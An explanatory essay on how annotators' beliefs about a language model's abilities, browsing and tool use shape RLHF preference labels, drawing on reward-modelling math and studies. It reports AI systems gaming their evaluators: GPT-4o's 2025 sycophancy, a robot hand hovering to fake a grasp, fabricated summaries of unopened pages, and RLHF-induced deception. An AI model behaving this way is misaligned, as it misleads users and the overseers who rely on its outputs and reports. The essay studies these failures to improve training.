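# How Annotators' Beliefs About Language Models Affect the Preference Data They Give

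## How preference labels train a model, and where beliefs enter

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies that build chatbots on these models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), first train them on enormous amounts of text, then partly on human judgements. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. Developers treat the label as information about the two responses, but the choice can also depend on what the annotator believes about the model, such as whether it looked the answer up or how much it knows, and about how the choice will be used. When a wrong belief changes the choice, the model is trained on that mistake.

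### From a click to a changed model

Training on preference labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a system tries something, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards whatever earned a higher reward. Traditionally, a designer writes the rule that sets the reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that this works badly for many tasks because success is hard to define formally and systems exploit gaps in the rule. One game-playing agent, for example, quit early to avoid negative rewards. Nobody has a formula for a good letter of condolence, but most people can say which of two letters is better, and comparing them is much less work than writing a perfect one for the system to copy.

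The procedure, in its plainest form, has five steps.

1. The model receives a prompt. Say a user asks when the old mill in their town closed.
2. The model writes two responses. Response A is "It closed in 1911." Response B is "I think it closed in 1911, but the local archive would know for certain."
3. An annotator picks one of them.
4. The developer collects a large number of such picks and fits a reward model to them. This is a second model, which takes any prompt and response and returns a score.
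5. The developer trains the first model to write responses that score highly. Researchers call a system's behaviour its policy, meaning the probability of each possible response to each prompt, so this last step changes the policy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) briefly describes how the company carries out the fifth step. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Annotators can also give other kinds of feedback. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) lists yes-or-no judgments of one response, rankings of several, and comments in ordinary language.

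RLHF uses a reward model because human labour is scarce, as Lodoen and Orchard point out. Once fitted, the model scores responses that no person ever reads, so a quirk in the labels spreads beyond the pairs that annotators saw. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers still argue about how well RLHF works, and they list the worry that the trained system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

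The fourth step needs an assumption about how choices relate to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, and r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. This probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

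Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about the mill and 73 pick A (the figures are invented). The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. During fitting, each label pushes the gap toward the annotator's choice by the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice. When the gap is about 1, each pick of A pushes it up by 0.27 and each pick of B pushes it down by 0.73, so the 73 picks of A balance the 27 picks of B and the gap stops changing.

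Now suppose that most of these annotators assumed the model had looked the date up, when in fact it answered from memory. If they had known this, more of them would have welcomed the "I think" in B, and perhaps only 40 would have picked A. The fitted gap in reward would then be the logarithm of 40/60, about −0.4, so it would change sign even though the texts and the annotators were the same. Over many prompts like this one, labels based on the mistaken assumption would train the model to drop its expressions of doubt, while labels from the informed annotators would train it to keep them.

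The formula has no term for what the annotators thought was going on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard approaches to RLHF assume people choose based only on what they saw. The fitting procedure attributes the 73 people's choice of A to the words of A, whatever their reasons were.

### Who gives the labels in 2026

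Laboratories publish little about their annotators, but their recent documents show that people still choose between responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July of that year, states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists preference data among both the text and the images used to train the same model. It adds that the company may train on a chat if the user reports feedback on it, for instance with the thumbs buttons.

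OpenAI discloses less on this point. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company trains on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out, and hires experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. It doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or preference labels, so outsiders can't tell how much of either was used to train GPT-6 Astra. ChatGPT does sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce one such screen and presume that the choice will help train a reward model, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) says its own research team produced the question-and-answer data for the later training of its V4 models, by hand or automatically, and that a small portion may be based on user input.

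A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, so it isn't quite a preference label. Developers can still turn it into a reward.

Annotators often disagree with each other. Lodoen and Orchard report an agreement rate of 76% for the annotators OpenAI selected through screening to train GPT-3, and 63% for a group at Anthropic. Some of the disagreement comes from taste and some surely comes from carelessness. Some could also come from different beliefs about the model, but we can't separate the three causes using only a record of who picked what.

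Automatic methods have also replaced much of the human labeling. Where a program can check the outcome, as with a sum or a piece of code that must pass tests, developers can reward the correct result directly without asking for anyone's opinion. For tasks with no such check, RLHF traditionally needs extensive human annotation to train a reward model that returns a single score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the same V4 models, describes replacing that kind of reward model with the language model itself, which judges responses using rubrics, or written lists of what a good answer should contain. DeepSeek also trains the model to judge better, and reports that the approach needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations."

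Rubrics can also fail by rewarding unsupported answers. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-generated rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, where the honest response is to say so. In one medical example, the excerpts reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no numerical probability of prevention, but the rubric gave an unsupported inference a higher reward than a response faithful to the evidence.

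None of these documents gives the share of training that still relies on human choices, and it probably differs a lot between companies. Where a developer keeps only a small set of human judgements and has a model generalise from them, each judgement seems to influence training more than one label did among very many. The remaining judgements also seem to concern things no program can verify, such as tone, advice, or how much doubt to express. Annotators' beliefs about the model can affect these judgements, but they can't affect whether its code passes tests.

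### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how much user feedback can change a model that hundreds of millions of people use. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

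The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal.

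The checks before launch failed. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI measures such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Part of the test therefore relied on the same sort of reaction that had helped train the model, and a model that pleases people will tend to pass such a test. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong call.

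So clicks can quickly change a model's behaviour, but users' beliefs about the model may or may not have played a part here. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan may simply enjoy praise. Or they may think the model assessed the plan and found it good, and would not have given the thumbs-up had they known it was praising nearly everybody's plan. OpenAI's accounts contain nothing on what users believed, so we can't tell from them which of these happened, or how often.

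### Belief effects and distortions

The two users in that example clicked the same way for different reasons, and three terms help describe the difference. A person's *mental model* of a system is their working beliefs about what it is, what it can do and how it works. A *belief effect* is a change in a preference label caused by the annotator's belief about the model, with the responses and the annotator's values held fixed. A *distortion* is a belief effect that comes from a false belief.

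A false belief distorts a label if correcting it would change the annotator's choice, with their values and the two texts held the same. An annotator who picked "It closed in 1911" because they thought the model had consulted a record, and who would switch on learning that it hadn't, gave a distorted label. Another annotator may hold the same false belief but pick the same response because they find "I think" tiresome. They would make the same choice after being corrected, so the belief did not distort their label.

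Belief effects can also be useful to the developer. An annotator who knows that a model has no web access will mark down a response that opens with "I just checked the museum's website," because the claim is false.

A small change to the Bradley–Terry formula makes all this more exact. Let b stand for what the annotator believes about the model, and let u(A, b) be how good response A seems to them given that belief:

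$$P(A \succ B \mid b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A,b) - u(B,b))}}$$

Holding values fixed means keeping the function u the same while b changes. The developer fits r(A) and r(B), which do not include b, so the fitted scores also reflect whatever the annotators believed. Dandekar and colleagues propose a preference model of this general kind for one sort of belief, about what a system will be able to do after training.

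If b adds the same amount to both responses, the amounts cancel in the formula and the belief has no effect on the comparison. An annotator who thinks the model is a genius may overrate both answers and still choose between them exactly as a sceptic would. A belief changes a comparison only if it favours one response over the other. For example, the belief that the model looked up a date favours an answer that states the date flatly over one that expresses doubt. A thumbs-up rates a single response, so overrating doesn't cancel out and can change the label.

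Nobody can run the test on a single person, because no one can see the same pair for the first time twice. Researchers can divide people at random, give the groups different beliefs, and compare their choices. This gives an average effect but doesn't show whose labels changed. The correction can also change more than the intended belief. People told that a model answers from memory, for example, may come to think less of it altogether. For some beliefs, such as whether a model has feelings, there is no agreed truth to correct anyone with. An experiment can still show that such a belief affects labels, but calling the effect a distortion takes a further argument. Labels can also mislead for reasons unrelated to beliefs about the model, for instance when the annotator had no real preference.

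### Two kinds of evidence

Researchers can test for belief effects directly by changing what people believe about a system, showing everyone the same material and measuring their choices. Dandekar and colleagues did this with simulated driving. They showed some participants a car that drove well and others a car that crashed, then asked them to choose between clips. Experiments like this are rare, and this one used videos of a car rather than written answers.

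Far more research studies what users of language models believe, or how much they trust the models, without collecting preference labels. It can bear on the question only by inference, and the inference has two weak points. The first is that findings about users may not hold for annotators. This is less of a concern when the annotators are ordinary users. Paid annotators work from instructions and see many responses, so their mental models may well be different, though not necessarily better. Lodoen and Orchard, for example, cite research in which the instructions themselves swayed the people following them.

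The second is the step from trust to choice. A survey showing that people trust chatbots too much in general is weak evidence about which of two responses they would pick, because the excess trust may raise both equally and cancel out. Evidence that people trust confident wording more than doubtful wording is more informative, since two responses to the same prompt often differ in that way. Even then, someone has to show that the preference comes from a belief about the model rather than a liking for confident prose.

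## Beliefs about what the model will be able to do

An annotator who compares two plans has to guess how well the system will carry them out. A bold plan may be the better choice only if the system can finish it. Dandekar and colleagues worked out mathematically how this guess can affect a preference label, ran simulations, and tested in their driving study whether changing people's guesses changes their choices. The theory comes from research on agents, which are systems that take a series of actions, so its annotator compares two short stretches of behaviour, called segments.

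### Three accounts of what a label reflects

Each account below uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(g(\sigma_1) - g(\sigma_2))}}$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and g is how good a segment seems to the annotator. The number α sets how closely choices follow the difference in g. At α = 0 the annotator is equally likely to choose either segment, and at a very large α they almost always choose the one with the higher g. The accounts differ only in their definition of g.

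Most RLHF research assumes that annotators add up the rewards they saw:

$$g_{\text{return}}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call the discounted sum of these rewards the return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued that people don't judge clips by this sum. They describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The sum favours the first car, because the scrape lowers the total and the coming crash hasn't yet lowered it. The sum can also favour buying a lottery ticket if the clip happens to show a winning one.

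They proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead, and measured it with the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

V is the return an agent can expect from situation s if it follows policy π. Q is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows π. The advantage of the action is Q minus V. If you play one move in a chess game and then hand the board to someone else, the advantage of your move is how much better or worse their prospects are than if they had chosen the move themselves. A sharp sacrifice may have a good advantage if a grandmaster takes over but a terrible one if a beginner does.

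For Knox and colleagues, the player who takes over is always perfect. A star marks this optimal policy:

$$g_{\text{regret}}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{*}(s_t,a_t)$$

No action can beat perfect play, so A* is never above 0. The negative of its total over a segment is the regret, which measures how far the segment fell short of perfect play. When they collected people's labels for behaviour in a simulated grid of squares, regret predicted the choices better than return did, and the rewards fitted with it led to behaviour that better matched people's wishes. They acknowledge that this account needs annotators who can recognise a good decision, which is less likely where annotators have less expertise. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when developers follow the usual practice of fitting such labels as though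 they described reward.

Dandekar and colleagues, whose team includes Knox, replace the perfect player with the one the annotator expects:

$$g_{\text{belief}}(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$$

The policy π_belief is the annotator's estimate of how the agent will behave after training. It expresses a capability belief mathematically and corresponds to b in the general formula for belief effects. When an annotator expects a flawless agent, the regret and belief formulas predict the same labels. The evidence favoring regret over return is therefore consistent with both formulas, and we need cases where the annotator expects a flawed agent to distinguish them.

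### A safe path and a risky one

Dandekar and colleagues give a small example. An agent can take a safe path, which ends in a reward of 0, or a risky path, which leads to a second choice between an action that wins 10 points and one that loses 10. The annotator sees only the first step of each path and picks one.

The opening step gives no reward, so the two segments are equal under the return account. If the agent is sure to choose well afterwards, the risky step is worth 10. If it wins with probability p, the step is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. An annotator who expects the agent to win 90% of the time values the step at +8, but it is worth −2 if the true rate is 40%.

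| What the annotator goes by | Risky step | Safe step | Chance of picking the risky step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shown in the segment | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Perfect play afterwards | +10 | 0 | 73% |
| Belief that the agent wins 90% of the time | +8 | 0 | 69% |
| Belief that the agent wins 40% of the time | −2 | 0 | 45% |

The last column uses α = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, and the table ignores discounting. It lists values of Q instead of advantages, which doesn't affect the comparison because both segments begin in the same place and so have the same V.

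If the agent actually wins 40% of the time but most of its annotators expect 90%, training on their labels steers it onto the risky path, where it averages −2 instead of the 0 it would get on the safe path. The opposite mistake is worse in this example. If the agent wins 90% of the time but annotators expect 40%, their labels steer it onto the safe path, where it gets 0 instead of an average of 8.

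The preferred option flips at a win rate of 50%. An annotator who expects 95% when the truth is 60% has made a large error, but it points them to the correct path anyway. Another who expects 51% when the truth is 49% has made a tiny error and picks the wrong one. (The tiny error is also cheap, since at 49% the risky path loses only 0.2 on average.)

The annotator's label concerns only the first step, so the agent can't learn from it to choose the winning action at the second. If the agent learns this from other labels in the same batch, the risky path becomes a good one to recommend. The right belief for an annotator therefore depends on what the rest of the training will achieve, which the annotator usually can't know.

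Dandekar and colleagues call a belief ideal if, for a fixed set of pairs, it produces the labels that would give the trained agent the highest return. Annotators should assume perfect behaviour if labels are unlimited and error-free and the agent can represent any policy, but that may be the wrong assumption if labels are few or noisy, or the agent is limited. They concede that holding the ideal belief might require an oracle's knowledge of the environment and of how the agent learns. What real annotators imagine is an open question. They may picture the agent as it behaves now, similar agents they have met before, or the best they think such an agent could ever do.

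### How much a wrong belief can cost

The theory also includes a limit on the damage. Let δ be the size of the annotator's error about one action in one situation, and let J be the return a policy can expect overall. Then

$$J(\text{trained on the mistaken labels}) \;\ge\; J(\text{trained on the ideal labels}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The argument has three steps.

1. An error of size δ changes the agent's behaviour only if it lifts the misjudged action above the one that the ideal labels favour. For that to happen, the two actions must lie within δ of each other in true value. Each time the agent takes the wrong one, it therefore loses at most δ.
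2. A standard result lets us add these losses up. As the lecture notes *Approximate Planning* state it, the difference in return between two policies equals the advantages of one policy's actions, measured against the other policy, over all the states the first one visits.
3. The agent might face the same situation at every step. Its visits, discounted, then add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

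This last factor is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, though these are worst cases. In the safe-or-risky example, the annotator misjudged the risky step by 10 points (+8 against −2), but the agent faces the choice once and loses 2.

The proof makes strong assumptions about both annotators and the agent. It assumes that each segment is one action long and that annotators always pick the option they value more. It also assumes that the agent stores a separate decision for every situation, and that training yields a fixed policy that matches every label. A language model meets none of the conditions on the agent, because it generalises from each label to unlabelled prompts and generates its words partly at random.

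Dandekar and colleagues' 2025 proof also doesn't match their definition of an ideal belief. The proof assumes that the ideal belief is correct about how much each action is worth, but the definition only requires a belief that produces the right labels. If several beliefs do, the annotator's error, δ, is the distance to the nearest one. For the agent that wins 40% of the time, a belief in a 49.9% win rate leads to the safe path, so it counts as ideal. An annotator who believes the win rate is 50.1% differs from that ideal by 0.04 points but sends the agent down the risky path, for a loss of 2 points. Moving both beliefs closer to 50% shrinks δ towards zero while the loss stays at 2, so no bound proportional to δ can hold. The theorem does hold if δ measures the distance from the true values, so it is best read that way.

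If the annotator makes several errors but misjudges no more than one action in each situation, the same reasoning holds, with δ as the largest error. If they misjudge two actions in one situation, in opposite directions, the agent can lose almost twice δ. Suppose path A will bring the agent 6 points and the annotator expects 3, while path B will bring 0.2 and the annotator expects 3.2. Both errors are 3, so δ is 3. The annotator prefers B, and the agent loses 5.8 points.

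That loss can exceed the limit given by the single-error formula. If the agent makes this choice once and γ is 0.25, the limit is 4. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 30, so the same choice made once does not exceed it. Replacing δ with 2δ makes the formula safe in general. The same factor of two appears in a 1994 theorem by Singh and Yee, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates with a proof. Under that theorem, if an agent's estimates of how good each state is are off by at most ε, and it always acts on those estimates, it loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε at γ = 0.99.

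The main lesson of the mathematics is that a mistaken belief about capability does the most harm in situations the agent meets repeatedly, and this remains true if the limit is doubled.

### A simulation where optimism won

Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory with simulated annotators and a simple agent that moved through a grid of squares. They varied how unreliably the agent behaved and, separately, how capable the annotators assumed it to be. Assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake, and the trained agents' returns were typically highest when the annotators' belief about the agent's ability was close to the theoretical ideal.

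One column of their table shows the opposite result. When the agent's noise was 0.1, annotators who assumed a perfect agent produced a return of 3.11, more than twice the 1.47 from annotators with the accurate belief.

This could be chance variation between training runs. It could also be that annotators who believe the agent is perfect give clearer labels about which route is best, and that an agent with only a little noise can mostly follow them. Either way, the result is compatible with the formal theory, which defines the ideal belief as whichever one leads to the best trained agent, whether or not it is accurate. That also makes the theory hard to refute. The result is still evidence against the simpler rule that developers might take from the work, that annotators should know exactly how good the agent is. That rule failed at low noise in this gridworld, and nobody knows where a language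 model would fall on such a scale.

### People who watched a car drive well or crash

The simulations assume that annotators use capability beliefs. To test whether people do, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants. Before asking for any preferences, they showed one group videos of a car driving safely and another group videos of it driving unsafely. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of driving clips. The theory predicts that someone who has watched the car drive well will be more willing to accept a route that demands skill.

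The analysis covered 46 people in each group. Those who had seen a few videos of safe driving made significantly different choices from those who had seen a few of unsafe driving (p = 0.015). A difference at least this large would turn up about 1.5% of the time if the videos had no effect. The effect was moderate, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you compare every person in one group with every person in the other, Cliff's delta is the share of comparisons that go one way minus the share that go the other. Leaving ties aside, 0.31 means a split of roughly 65 to 35.

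Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, but the groups may have been too small to show a difference. With 46 people per group, Cliff's delta has to reach roughly 0.24 to be significant. If the no-video group lay halfway between the other two, it would differ from each by only about 0.15. So we can't tell whether good driving made people bolder, bad driving made them more cautious, or both. Comparing every pair of groups also takes three tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false positive. A simple correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The p-value of 0.015 is only just below that, unless it has already been corrected.

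A more serious limitation is that the analysis used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The videos may have changed how confident people felt as well as what they preferred. Somebody who has just watched a crash might become certain about avoiding a cliff edge and unsure about everything else. The remaining answers in the two groups would then come from different people or different pairs, and the filtering could explain part of the gap between the groups. Developers also normally keep many hesitant preference labels. The belief effect among those could be smaller, because hesitant people answer more randomly, or larger, because a belief can more easily change a close decision.

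It is also unclear what the videos changed. Seeing a crash may lower someone's opinion of this particular car, which is a capability belief. It may also remind them that crashes are horrible, so that they weigh danger more heavily whoever is driving. Only the first is a belief effect, because a belief effect requires the annotator's values to stay the same. One way to separate the two would be to show some participants a crash by a different car and see whether their choices shift as much.

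The experiment did not end with a trained car, so no one's beliefs about the car's future ability could be false. It provides evidence that beliefs have an effect, but it doesn't show a distortion, which would require a false belief.

Even so, the experiment helps distinguish the regret formula from the belief formula. The regret formula has no term for what the annotator thinks of the driver, so it can't account for the result if the videos did work through beliefs.

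### Rewards written for an imagined machine

Beliefs about ability can also mislead someone who writes the reward by hand. They choose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the machine they imagine, but the real machine may respond to it differently. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) built a formal theory around this idea in *Expectation Alignment*.

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's simplest example, one switch takes a machine to a safe state and another takes it to an unsafe state, and the machine can do nothing more in either. A supervisor wants the safe state but mistakes each switch for the other, so the supervisor rewards pressing the wrong one and the machine ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the other switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that sometimes no reward both satisfies the person,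 given their beliefs, and produces what they want from the real machine. They conclude that it makes little sense to look for the one true reward in such cases, and that the machine should instead work out what the person expected to happen and aim for that.

The proof relies on rewards being attached to actions. The machine can't act once it has reached an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If the supervisor could reward the machine for reaching the safe state, the confusion about switches would do no harm. Preference labels have a similar problem when annotators judge a first step rather than an outcome, because they have to predict how the system will continue.

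Mechergui and Sreedharan also wrote a program that recovers the person's expectations. It takes the stated reward and a description of the person's beliefs, and computes the best behaviour in the world as the person imagines it. Any state this behaviour always reaches might be a goal, and any state it never reaches might be forbidden. The program then searches for a way to reach all the possible goals and avoid all the possibly forbidden states in the real world. If it can't find one, it queries the person about the states that cause the conflict and searches again.

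They tested the program on five kinds of grid puzzle. In one, the machine could use a moving walkway that the person didn't know about. The program needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the puzzle, and took less than four minutes even on the largest grids. For comparison, they adapted an older method that infers the intended reward from the stated one and can't ask questions. Its solutions violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average.

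No people took part, though. A computer answered every question correctly, and the program began with a complete description of the person's mistaken beliefs, which is the hardest thing to obtain in practice. The work also leaves out cases where people underestimate how well the machine reasons. It clarifies the logic of the problem but doesn't show how often people write rewards based on mistaken beliefs about the machine.

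### Plans, unfinished work and finished answers

Language models now do much of their work as agents, in many steps, and the driving examples apply most easily to this kind of work. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to speed up a slow web page. One response proposes rebuilding the whole reporting system behind the page, and the other proposes repairing a single database query. An annotator who sees only the two proposals may assume the model can finish the rebuild, and prefer it because it would fix the cause for good. If the model usually abandons such projects halfway and leaves the code broken, the annotator has labelled the wrong proposal as better. The reward model then generalises from that label, and the assistant learns to propose ambitious plans to other users too.

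Annotators can also underestimate a model. An estimate that was right for one model can be too low for the next, so an annotator whose impression comes from an older, weaker model may keep choosing the small repair when the current model could have managed the rebuild. An assistant trained on those choices would attempt less than it could do.

For a finished answer, the formula leaves no room for a capability belief. When actions have predictable effects, most of the terms in the sum of advantages cancel, and what remains after n steps is

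$$g_{\text{belief}}(\sigma) = \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t r_t}_{\text{reward shown}} + \gamma^n V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_n) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_0)$$

The last term is the value of the starting point, which is the same for two responses to the same prompt and so doesn't affect the comparison. The middle term is the value the annotator expects from the point where the segment stops. If nothing follows the response, that value is zero, and the annotator should judge only the response itself. Knox and colleagues note that regret likewise reduces to the sum of rewards when both segments start in the same place and run to the end.

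So the theory predicts that capability beliefs will strongly affect how annotators label plans, opening moves in long conversations, offers of further help, and a coding agent's half-finished work, but will not affect how they label self-contained answers to factual questions. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling two groups different things about how often a model completes long tasks, then having both groups compare plans and, separately, finished answers. If the beliefs changed only the labels on plans, that would support the formula much more specifically than the driving study does.

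An annotator's beliefs about what the model can do might still affect how they judge finished answers, in a way the formula misses. For example, a model might solve a long calculation correctly in two ways, once with a calculator and once, more elegantly, without one. An annotator may pick the elegant solution, and training will then encourage the model to work without a calculator in general, which may often lead to wrong answers. A more careful annotator would ask whether the model could succeed that way again. Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this danger with a drawing of a car that falls off a cliff while trying to copy a path it was rewarded for. But for a whole segment with predictable steps, the terms in the formula that would represent a mistake along the way cancel.

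It is unknown whether annotators think about what the model can do. Someone who rates a proposal in a few seconds may favour it because it sounds good, without asking whether the model could carry it out. The label might then favour the ambitious plan just as strongly, but telling the annotator the model's success rate would not necessarily change their choice. Dandekar and colleagues recommend bringing annotators' beliefs closer to what the agent can do, which can help only to the extent that annotators use those beliefs when they choose. For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by having the model carry out both proposals and asking annotators which result they prefer. This takes more computing and more of the annotators' time, and it isn't possible for advice that a user will follow over several months.

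## Assumed memory, web access and tool use

Annotators can be wrong about what a model has already done, even when the answer is finished and they don't have to guess what it will do next. They may think it opened a web page, ran a program or remembered an earlier conversation when it only wrote text that reads as if it had, and then reward it for something it didn't do. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this in some detail, but the evidence on how many people hold such beliefs comes from chat logs, interviews and a survey, none of which measured preference labels.

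### A robot hand in front of a ball

In the best-known case, from 2017, OpenAI trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. One robot was meant to grasp an object, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that it instead moved its manipulator between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to have a grip. Evaluators sometimes took this for a real grasp and approved.

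The evaluators rightly wanted a grasp, and they rewarded what looked like one. From that angle, a hand in front of a ball looks nearly the same as a hand around it. Hovering is presumably easier to learn than gripping, so the robot could have learned to hover through trial and error without intending any trick. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

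The text of a response may not show whether the model used a tool. The sentence "I've read the article you linked" looks the same whether or not the model fetched the article.

### Scores that follow what the annotator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the robot hand example to suggest instead interpreting feedback in light of what the evaluator believed. If the developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, the approval is evidence that holding the ball is good. The developer can then reward real grasps and ignore the hovering.

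To make this exact, they describe behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the code contains a security flaw". Each feature has a true strength, λ, and a strength that the annotator believes it has, ε. It also has a value to the annotator, R. Then

$$\text{true worth} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{score given} = \sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i$$

The robot example can be described with one feature, "the ball is in the hand", which has a value of 1. The feature's true strength is 0, but the evaluator believes it is 1 and so gives a score of 1 to behaviour worth 0. Using the same R in both sums holds the annotator's values fixed while their belief changes.

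The believed features can differ from the true ones because the annotator didn't see everything, as with the camera, or saw everything but couldn't judge it, as with a long mathematical proof. A *human belief model* lists the features, their true and believed strengths for each piece of behaviour, and anything the developer already knows about the values. The developer then has to work out R from the scores.

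In an earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and other colleagues treated an annotator's belief as a probability distribution over every sequence of events that might have produced what the annotator saw. They argued that RLHF can produce deception when annotators see only part of what happened, because a model can earn as much reward by appearing to do better as by doing better. Lang and Forré doubt that people form such distributions and think it more realistic that people notice a few features.

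### A summary of a page the model never opened

Suppose a user pastes a link and asks a model without web access to summarise the page. Response A is a fluent summary the model made up, perhaps from the words in the address. In Response B, the model says it can't open links and offers to summarise the text if the user pastes it in.

The annotators in this example all have the same values, which are invented for illustration. They value a real summary at 2, an honest admission of a limit at 0, a refusal to do something the model could have done at −1, and a made-up summary at −3.

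| Annotator's belief | How response A looks | How response B looks | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can browse | Real summary: 2 | Needless refusal: −1 | 95% |
| The model can't browse | Made-up summary: −3 | Honest admission: 0 | 5% |

The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to differences of 3 and −3. The belief about browsing raises A by five points and lowers B by one, so its effect doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

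If most of the annotators think the language model can browse, the reward model learns to score a confident account of a linked page above an admission that the language model couldn't read it. Training then makes invented summaries more common and admissions rarer. The effect would be weaker if the annotators' beliefs were mixed. The trained model would also give its users fewer reasons to doubt that it can browse, and some of those users supply the next round of feedback.

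An annotator who opens the link and compares the page with response A will see that the summary is wrong, whatever they believe about browsing. So the belief matters most when annotators don't check, which is likely when checking takes five minutes and choosing takes ten seconds. Even checking can fail to reveal that the model never opened the page, because the model may describe a well-known page correctly from its training data.

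### Recovering the values behind mistaken scores

Suppose the developer learns that all its annotators thought the model could browse. It can then correctly infer from a 95% preference for A that they value a real summary three points above a needless refusal. It can't learn from these labels how they value a made-up summary or an honest admission, because none of them thought they were looking at either.

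Lang and Forré call the leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. Let 𝓔 be a table of believed features, with one row for each response the annotators judged, and let Λ be a table of true features, with one row for each response the model could ever give. Suppose we change the values by some amounts R′. The annotators' scores can't reveal the change if 𝓔R′ = 0, but the change may still alter what some responses are truly worth. The ambiguity collects all such hidden alterations:

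$$\text{ambiguity} = \{\Lambda R' : \mathcal{E}R' = 0\}$$

In the browsing example, raising the value of a made-up summary by 5 would bring it to 2, the same as a real summary, without changing any of the scores these annotators gave. The labels therefore fit those values as well as they fit the true ones. A developer who knows what the annotators believed can remove the undeserved reward for a made-up summary, but can't work out from those beliefs how heavily to penalise it.

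To learn that, the developer needs cases in which the same annotators recognise that a summary is made up. It could show them the text of a page beside a summary that plainly doesn't match it, and ask them to compare that summary with a response admitting that the model couldn't read the page.

Lang and Forré make the same point with computer code. Their evaluator judges four blocks of code, one of which contains a security flaw that the evaluator misses. A reward for adding security flaws would fit all four scores perfectly. If the developer adds a fifth block with a flaw that the evaluator notices, this ambiguity disappears, even though the evaluator still misses the flaw in the earlier block.

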